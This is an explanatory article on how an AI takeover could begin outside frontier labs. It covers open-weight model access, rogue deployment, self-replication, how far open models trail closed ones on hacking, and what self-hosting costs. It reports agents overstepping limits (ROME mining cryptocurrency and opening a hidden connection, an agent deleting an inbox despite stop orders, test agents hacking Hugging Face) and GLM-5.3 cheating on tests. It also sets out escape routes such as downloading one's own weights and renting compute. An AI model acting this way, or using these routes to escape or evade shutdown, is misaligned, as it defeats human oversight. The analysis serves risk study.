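# AI takeover scenarios that start outside the frontier labs

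## What it means for an AI takeover to start outside a frontier lab

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain so much power that humanity can no longer decide its own future. Most written accounts of how one might happen begin inside a frontier lab, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind whose models are among the most capable. The much-disputed scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, centers on the newest model of a fictional market leader. But many people outside the labs now run, modify and build on capable models, and a takeover could in principle begin with one of their systems, for example on a rented server or in a little-known company's training cluster.

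This possibility tends not to fit either of two better-known risks, misuse by people and loss of control at a developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats freely downloadable models mainly as a misuse problem and discusses loss of control in connection with developers automating their own safety work, so a downloadable model that nobody is misusing or controlling has no obvious place in either discussion.

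### Who holds the weights

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, copy and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. This may be a chat website or an API, which lets other programs send the model text and receive its replies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file.

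Many safety measures depend on the developer hosting the model. A developer that does so can monitor use, suspend accounts, update safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses each of these powers over a copy once someone has downloaded it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about identity checks on users and filters on inputs and outputs, since both need an interface that the developer runs. The developer also cannot reverse the release, a problem that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the "irreversibility dilemma".

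Prompts that trick a model into harmful behaviour work on closed models as well as open ones, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges. Open weights also allow tampering, in which outsiders retrain the model itself. The result is a derivative, a model made by altering an existing one, often by someone with no connection to the original developer.

A model alone only turns text into more text. To act, it needs software that supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. That software is called an agent framework, and the framework and model together are an agent. Scientific American describes agents as models connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on their own. OpenClaw, a free framework that people install on their own computers, is a well-known example. The framework can run on someone's computer while every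 decision comes from a closed model in a lab's data centre.

### Four origins

An AI takeover starts outside a frontier lab if someone other than a lab is running the system when control is lost. The simplest case involves an open-weight model. Suppose a student downloads Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rents a server and leaves the model running unattended as an agent. Moonshot cannot see what the agent does. The same would be true of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, so a takeover by a frontier lab's open-weight model can still start outside the lab. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which limits what the student's agent can do.

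A small developer still has every means of controlling its own model, but may have few people to use them. There is no clear example from a truly small developer. The closest is ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated lab was training in an environment it believed was sealed. Meyer's *When AI Goes Rogue* reports that the engineers woke to security alerts and first suspected a human intruder, but ROME had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. A lab backed by Alibaba isn't small, but the case shows that control can lapse during training, before there is a release for regulators or customers to examine.

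Hobbyists' agents have so far done smaller things. Furze's *Rogue AI* mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist to another person's AI assistant. If such an agent calls a closed model, control is split between the owner, who can unplug the computer, and the lab, which can close the account. But the lab receives requests from a great many customers and may have no reason to look at this one's. The agent could copy its framework and stored notes to another machine, but not the model, so it would still depend on a service that the lab can withdraw.

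According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already used fine-tuning (a short round of further training) specifically to disable the safeguards of thousands of text models. The paper also notes that an open model often passes through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions. One person might strip out the refusals, another compress the file to fit a home graphics card, and a third build an agent on the result. Any tests by the original developer would have been on a model that behaved differently.

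These origins overlap, since a hobbyist's agent may well run on a derivative of an open-weight model. A stolen or leaked lab model is harder to classify. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Shlegeris, 2024) uses "rogue deployment" for any running of a model without its developer's safety measures. Its examples include an AI that copies itself to unmonitored servers and a person who steals the model and runs it in their own data centre. Both involve a failure at the lab, but the loss of control happens in different places. If an AI arranges its own escape, the developer loses control of it inside the lab, so the case belongs with the usual scenarios. If a thief steals the model and later loses control of it, that loss happens outside the lab. By then the model is in much the same position as an open-weight one, except that fewer people have it unless it has leaked publicly.

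Shlegeris argues that the copy's location matters because a lab that discovers an unauthorised copy in its own data centre can shut down or, if necessary, destroy the whole site. The lab cannot do this if the copy is on hardware it cannot locate.

### Loss of control, misuse and the case between

From here on, "loss of control" means a state in which an AI system acts against its operator's wishes, or has no operator, and people cannot readily stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from research and legislation and found no consensus. A US Senate bill would include any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, covers many ordinary software faults. The 2025 version of the Singapore Consensus required "no clear path to regaining control".

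Stix and colleagues graded events by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a rough stand-in for both, and distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

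A case from February 2026 falls at the mild end of the scale. Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user, reported that her agent started deleting her inbox and kept going after she typed orders to stop, until she ran to the computer and killed the program. Takeover is harder to place. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain. Humanity could survive with no say over its future, which would fall short of extinction but be a greater loss than "bounded" suggests.

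None of this requires an AI to want anything. Some security specialists dislike the word "rogue" because it suggests motive. After incidents in the summer of 2026, an expert objected in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* that "capability is not the same thing as intent", and that people had built a test which rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the usual security controls and underestimated the model. The objection is fair about motives, but here a rogue agent is only an agent running outside any person's effective control, which can result from bad engineering as well as bad goals.

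Misuse is harm that an AI system causes by following a malicious person's wishes. Furze reports that a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. This was misuse if the agents were doing what the intruder wanted, even if the intruder hardly had to supervise them.

A person who deliberately starts an agent and gives it harmful goals or unlimited freedom falls between ordinary misuse and a pure loss of control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, distinguishes self-replicating agents that humans deploy deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and warns that people with few resources may soon be able to deploy the deliberate kind. It helps to sort such cases by whether the agent is doing what its operator wants and whether the operator could stop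 it. Both are true in ordinary misuse, and neither is true in a pure loss of control.

But someone might tell an agent to make money, keep itself running and never ask permission, and then find that it has spread to machines they cannot reach. The agent is still following its orders, even though the operator can no longer withdraw them. Such an event starts as misuse or recklessness and becomes loss of control. The change matters because the threat of prison may deter the operator before the launch, but an arrest afterwards does not stop the agent.

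### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping, infiltrating

News coverage has used "rogue AI" for several different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system by technical means or trickery. Human criminals already do this, at a cost that Sourbut puts in the trillions of dollars a year. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment in which an operator has placed the agent. Both have happened, and Sourbut's running example is the 2026 episode in which OpenAI agents under test hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Sourbut regards full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical but perhaps near. A fully escaped agent would be running where its operator could not reach it, and an agent that had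 infiltrated an organisation would be working against it from a position of trust.

Breaking in is easily confused with breaking out, but an agent that already has an internet connection can attack other people's systems without escaping from anything. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* observed in August 2026 that every incident reported up to then had come from tests of hacking ability, and only the Hugging Face one involved breaking out.

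The relative importance of the four types changes outside the labs. A hobbyist often gives an agent open internet access from the start, so there may be no containment to break. Full escape also gets easier in one respect. According to Palisade's paper, a rogue frontier system would have to smuggle out its weights or recreate them, and might then need specialised hardware to run on. An agent built on an open-weight model could download its own weights from a public site, though it would still need a machine to run on and a way to keep it. Infiltration might matter later, as a way for a weak outside agent to reach a large organisation's computing power or better models.

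### Five links

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) criticize the AI safety community for treating rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because it assumes an endless list of risks will follow. They would rather identify specific risks, of which cyberattack is currently the urgent one, and defend against those. It is reasonable to expect anyone who argues that a runaway agent could lead to a takeover to spell out the steps.

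An AI takeover that starts outside the frontier labs requires five things. Someone outside those labs must have a sufficiently capable model. Human control over it must end. The agent must copy itself to other machines, and it must get the money and computing power to keep the copies running. Finally, it must go from being able to survive to being able to overpower human institutions. The agent may get resources before it copies itself, since it might have to pay for a machine before moving to it.

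A takeover by this route needs every link to hold, so its probability is a product:

P(takeover) = P(model) × P(lapse | model) × P(copying | model, lapse) × P(resources | model, lapse, copying) × P(growth | all four)

The upright bar means "given that". The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of anything.

| Link | What has to happen by some fixed date | Made-up chance, given the links above it | Running product |
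|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model | A good enough model is in use outside the frontier labs | 80% | 80% |
| Lapse of control | At least one agent built on it runs with nobody able to stop it readily | 90% | 72% |
| Copying | Such an agent sets up working copies elsewhere | 50% | 36% |
| Resources | The copies secure money and computing power | 50% | 18% |
| Growth to takeover | They go on to gain power over humanity | 1% | 0.18% |

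Multiplying the links together gives a probability of about one in 550. The first four links are each at least as likely as not, so the total is low mainly because the last one, growth, is put at 1%. Raising that link to 10% would make the total 1.8%, while raising the lapse of control from 90% to certainty would raise the total only from 0.18% to 0.20%. Halving the probability of any link halves the total.

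Each row's probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Perhaps only 5% of all agents now running could copy themselves to another machine, but the copying row supposes a capable model already running loose, and the skills that got it there are likely to help it copy itself too. Using 5% here would make the total ten times too small. People can also overestimate the total by finding each step plausible and forgetting to multiply. Five steps at 80% each give about 33%.

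More attempts can make a takeover more likely, but how much more depends on whether the attempts are independent. If each of 100,000 agents had an independent one-in-a-million chance of completing a takeover, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 10%. The attempts would not be independent, however, because most agents would run on the same handful of models and meet the same defences. If a model cannot do what the last step requires, every agent running on it will fail for the same reason.

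Shlegeris offers some support for putting the small number at the end. He thinks starting a rogue deployment is fundamentally easy, perhaps twenty lines of code for someone with access to the weights, whereas causing a catastrophe takes either a few wildly superhuman actions or a very large number of lesser ones. Inside a lab, the developer's monitoring could catch the AI at each of those lesser actions. Shlegeris argued this from first principles, and about labs. Outside them the developer's monitoring is missing, so detection is left to others, such as banks, cloud companies and the security staff of the systems under attack. Whether they would notice in time depends partly on how quickly control is lost, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once.

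A scenario that fails at the last step before takeover can still leave rogue agents running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication", in which one or a few agents learn to copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so they keep running after the task an organisation deployed them for has ended. The organisation believes it has retired them, but they continue without oversight as a "shadow population" that uses up resources and takes actions for which the organisation may still be accountable.

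## How far freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones

A takeover that starts outside the labs would first need a capable model there, and the most capable models that outsiders can run themselves are open-weight. In 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best released closed models by two to ten months, depending on the test. For hacking, most recent estimates of the gap are four to seven months.

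### Months behind and points behind

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Researchers measure it by finding the date when a closed model first scored as high on a test as the open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons across several years. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier.

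The lag then grows by a day for every day without a better open release. On December 3, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, and its lag had grown to 93 days. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. Release-day figures understate the usual lag because each model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out.

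Another way to measure the gap is to subtract one model's score from the other's on the same day. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points on the Progress Index and K3.1 Pro had 337, a gap of 31. Gaps in points can change quickly. On another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it appeared in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it ahead of three leading closed models, all at 53, and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It had widened because newer closed models had come out.

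### General ability

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap between the best open and closed models on the same day was 7 points. The lag varied a lot. In 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

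Epoch AI measured the gap again in May 2026. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. On average, it had to go back four months. The same-day gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Because the first estimate was so uncertain, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

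*How far behind are open models*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reports longer lags, based on about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, and each of these counted as a lag of 4.3 months.

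The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers try to keep secret. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated its overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

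All these figures are for the strongest open models, which are far too large for a home computer, so a hobbyist with one graphics card is further behind. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Somala and Emberson found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

### How 8 points can be both four months and seven

Epoch's two results for early 2026, four months and 8 points, look inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, which is a pace of about 13 points a year. At that pace, closed models would need a little over seven months to gain 8 points:

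8 points ÷ 13 points per year × 12 months per year ≈ 7.4 months

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats near-ties. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch drew many random samples from its results and recalculated every model's score for each one. It counted an open model as level with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. An open model can therefore count as level with a more recent closed model despite a slightly lower best-estimate score, which shortens the measured lag. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

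The last month or so may come from the uneven pace of releases. Dividing the score gap by a yearly pace assumes that closed models improve steadily, but the top score stays flat until a better model comes out, then jumps. Suppose the top closed score is 150 from August 1 and jumps to 154 on November 1, and an open model scores 152 the following April 1. The first closed model to beat that score is then five months old. But a straight line between the two closed scores passes 152 in mid-September, which would give a lag of six and a half months.

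Four months have passed since the best closed model was last hard to distinguish from the best open one, and closed models took roughly seven months to build their 8-point lead.

When progress speeds up, the same gap in points also represents fewer months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index, 15 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro in April. That is about 27 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point lead takes three and a half months to build. If the pace holds, open models could stay four months behind and still fall further behind in points.

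### Hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested hacking in more detail. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, eight called for an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the other 44 lay in between. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

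AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

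Using both kinds of test, AISI estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. This narrowing runs against the trend in the 17-benchmark study, but both findings can be true because AISI tested only hacking.

A lag measured this way leaves out any recent jump that open models have yet to match. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2's four-month lag was measured against models it had already caught up with, so it didn't show how long open models would need to catch up with Mythos Preview.

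NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported results from July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The most capable models ran arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On Raschka's general measure, however, K3 was only 95 days behind.

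By autumn, open models had caught up with at least part of the April jump. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model with this ability five months earlier. Researchers at Epoch AI then had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users, and the model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 ranked highest among open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

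The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8. It compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that both models used the same tools and had no internet access, and that the testers had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards.

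One of AISI's cyber ranges imitates a small company with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack there in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2. With so few tries, that difference means little. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

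### What distorts the figures

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Test questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model to raise its scores on well-known tests. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public set of software problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 also scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. The gap may be wider only because the unpublished test is harder, but it matches the difference between public and private benchmarks in the LessWrong study.

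That study also gives reasons to think eight to ten months overstates the gap. People who run private tests often use another company's copy of an open model to avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer. If that company has set the model up badly, the score drops. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which may have raised closed models' scores. CAISI's coding result avoids the hosting problem, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

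Some tests are too easy to show a gap. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history since 2022 into eras and looks at the benchmarks that mattered in each.

A model can also score well by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 doing this in tests by the security company Irregular. Cheating makes a model look more skilled than it is, but a tendency to break rules in pursuit of a goal is worrying in itself.

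#### Long tasks

Most benchmarks consist of short tasks, whereas a runaway agent would have to keep working for days or weeks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or had trouble sustaining a long plan. If planning was the problem, short tests understate how far downloadable models trail on the long tasks an unsupervised agent would do.

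The other evidence for this is thin. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. A commenter on the LessWrong study pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had tested was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. It managed tasks of about 58 minutes, roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then almost nine months old. The attacks that K3.1 Pro completed in December suggest that open models have since improved at long tasks, although AISI ran those tests on different networks.

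#### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can shorten the lag because the follower doesn't have to repeat all the work behind the leading model's answers. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain K3's uneven results. If the copied answers covered general knowledge and programming but little hacking, K3 would have fallen behind on hacking in particular.

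Moonshot says K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. This counts against the idea that Chinese developers can only copy, but Moonshot could have collected American models' outputs earlier or evaded the stronger defences.

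The dispute affects how far anyone can project the present lag forward. A developer that depends on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so closed labs could slow it by guarding their outputs or delaying releases. Those measures would have much less effect on a developer with its own methods. Closed labs may also gain advantages that are hard to copy, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) gives training on live user feedback as an example. Another Interconnects article argues that open models are always catching up because closed models keep making new kinds of task possible.

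#### Models the labs have not released

All the measurements compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. Labs finish training a model some time before they release it, and they keep some models back for safety or commercial reasons, so a lab may have reached a given score earlier with a private model, as Raschka notes. Outsiders rarely know the real delay, but suppose Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before Fable 5.1 came out. K3.1 Pro's true lag at release would then be about four months instead of two.

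Epoch says its figure for the lag may be too low because some models are unreleased and because open models do worse on private tests. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. Open developers have unreleased models too, and Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights. A student or hobbyist cannot run a model until its weights are public, so the relevant comparison is between the best public weights and the best model inside any lab. That gap is longer than the published lags by an unknown amount.

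### The abilities that matter for loss of control

A runaway agent would need only the skills for the later steps of a takeover, from copying itself to gaining power. Researchers have measured how far freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones on only some of these skills.

| Ability | Why a runaway agent would need it | Lag in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | To take over machines or steal money and passwords | 4 to 7 months (AISI), 6 to 7 months (Barry) |
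| Programming | To build and repair its own tools | No separate figure in months, but a wide gap on CAISI's unpublished test |
| Long tasks without help | To keep working with no operator | Just under 7 months on one simulated network (AISI), with little other testing |
| General reasoning | To plan and cope with surprises | 4 months (Epoch AI), or 8 to 10 on private tests (*How far behind are open models*) |
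| Copying itself | To survive the loss of any one machine | Not measured |
| Earning money and renting computers | To pay for its copies | Not measured |
| Avoiding detection | To stop people shutting it down | Not measured directly, though the December ranges had antivirus software |
| Persuading people | To recruit helpers or deceive staff | Not measured |
| AI research | To improve itself or train a successor | Not measured |

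The overall lag is a poor guide to the lag in rows that have no measurement. Kimi K3 was about three months behind overall, but it failed every attempt at a kind of attack that the best closed models completed about half the time. AISI also warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

A short lag between closed and open models matters only if closed models can already do something dangerous. Once a closed model can reliably copy itself across well-defended networks, for example, the lag gives a rough idea of when a freely downloadable model will be able to do the same. If no closed model can yet overpower human institutions, open models that trail them cannot either, even if the lag is short.

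## What it costs to run and modify a capable model

Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, but renting a set of servers that can run it costs about $64 an hour. An outsider who wants to run a model independently has to pay for enough memory to hold the weights, the computing power to generate each word, and any further training needed to modify the model. In late 2026, a hobbyist could afford all three for a small model. Running one of the largest open-weight models continuously on rented chips cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, although hosting companies sold access to such models for much less.

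### Memory

The memory a model needs is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes that each weight takes up:

27 billion weights × 2 bytes = 54 GB

2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 GB (1.4 TB)

Developers commonly store each of a model's weights in two bytes, and they can save space by rounding the weights more coarsely. The H100, a widely rented Nvidia data-centre chip, usually has 80 GB of memory. A 27-billion-weight model takes up 54 GB at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one H100 with room for the text it is working on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights at about half a byte each, which is about 1,400 GB, so it needs at least 18 H100s.

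In practice, running Kimi K3 takes more chips than are needed just to hold it. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the download at 1.56 TB in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). That would fill 20 H100s, but the software divides each layer evenly among the chips, and K3's dimensions allow only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal parts. Dividing it into 16 parts would put about 98 GB on each chip, more than an H100 can hold, so Hyperstack used 32. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, gives the minimum as eight Nvidia B300s or 16 B200s.

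Outsiders can also compress a published model further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of K3's weights at about a third of a byte each, so the model can run on a single server with eight H200 chips. Rounding weights this coarsely usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

### Why experts save processing but not memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router selects 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights are active for each token.

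A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. K3 therefore does about 208 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size that used every weight would do 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many.

All of the experts have to stay in memory, because the router selects experts again at every layer for every token and may select any of them next. Compared with an ordinary 27-billion-weight model, K3 needs about four times the processing per token but 26 times the memory.

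Someone short of memory could leave the experts on a disk and fetch them as needed. But the active weights come to about 52 GB per token, and a fast consumer drive reads perhaps 7 GB a second, so each token could take seven seconds. At that speed, an agent would write about 12,000 tokens a day. On 16 of Nvidia's newest chips, vLLM produced 118 tokens a second for one user, and 370 when a small model predicted several tokens ahead.

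### What a home computer can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag might be longer in practice, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate was based on two question-answering tests, a general index and a ranking by users' preferences, none of which shows whether a small model can work unsupervised for days.

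By late November 2026, Epoch AI had not added a newer measurement to its findings on open models, but small models have clearly kept improving. Alibaba Cloud reports that its Qwen3.6-27B beats an earlier Alibaba model with 397 billion weights on all major coding benchmarks. Alibaba is describing its own product, and developers can tune models for such tests, but the claim fits the pattern Epoch found. At half a byte per weight, a 27-billion-weight model takes up 13.5 GB, which fits easily in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

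### Renting chips

Rents for the same chip vary a lot. In October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance, according to an updated edition of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Hyperstack's $64 an hour for 32 chips is only $2 each because it is a "spot" price, which means the company can take the machines back when it needs them.

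Newer chips cost more. A B300 rented for $10.85 an hour at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the eight that K3 needs would cost about $87 an hour.

Groups with enough money to rent chips cannot always get them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that capacity for immediate rental had sold out. Buying avoids the wait for rentals, but Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists an H100 at $25,000 to $35,000. Thirty-two would cost between $800,000 and $1.1 million, excluding servers.

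A small model needs much less hardware. At two bytes each, 27 billion weights take up 54 GB, which fits on one GPU with 96 GB of memory. In November, such a GPU typically rented for $1.38 to $1.46 an hour on the marketplaces that overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* tracked.

### Paying by the token

Most users of large open-weight models pay a hosting company for each token instead of renting chips, and the company spreads the cost of its servers over many customers. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) counted seven companies offering K3 through one marketplace on the day Moonshot published the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

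In AISI's hacking tests, a 100-million-token attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are open. These totals are low for so many tokens, probably because an agent resends most of the same text at every step and companies charge much less for text they have just processed.

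V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 on that network, so its $1.19 paid for a weaker attacker. AISI's cost per solved task is a fairer comparison because it covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so the true costs may differ.

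Hard tasks still add up. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built in Epoch AI's study cost roughly $1,000 each.

A host can close an agent's account just as a lab can, but the operator of an agent built on K3 could move the agent to another host.

### A month of continuous work

Suppose an agent works around the clock for 30 days. For the hosted models, assume it uses 100 million tokens a day, or about 2,000 steps if it rereads 50,000 tokens at each one. AISI's cost per run is then the cost of one day. For the home computer, assume it draws 700 watts and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

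| Arrangement | Basis | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-weight model at home | Electricity only, after buying the card | About $85 |
| 27-billion-weight model on a rented 96 GB card | $1.38 to $1.46 an hour | About $1,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro through a host | $1.19 a day | About $36 |
| GLM-5.2 through a host | $46 a day | About $1,400 |
| Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s | $64 an hour, spot price | About $46,000 |
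| Kimi K3 on eight rented B300s | About $87 an hour | About $62,000 |

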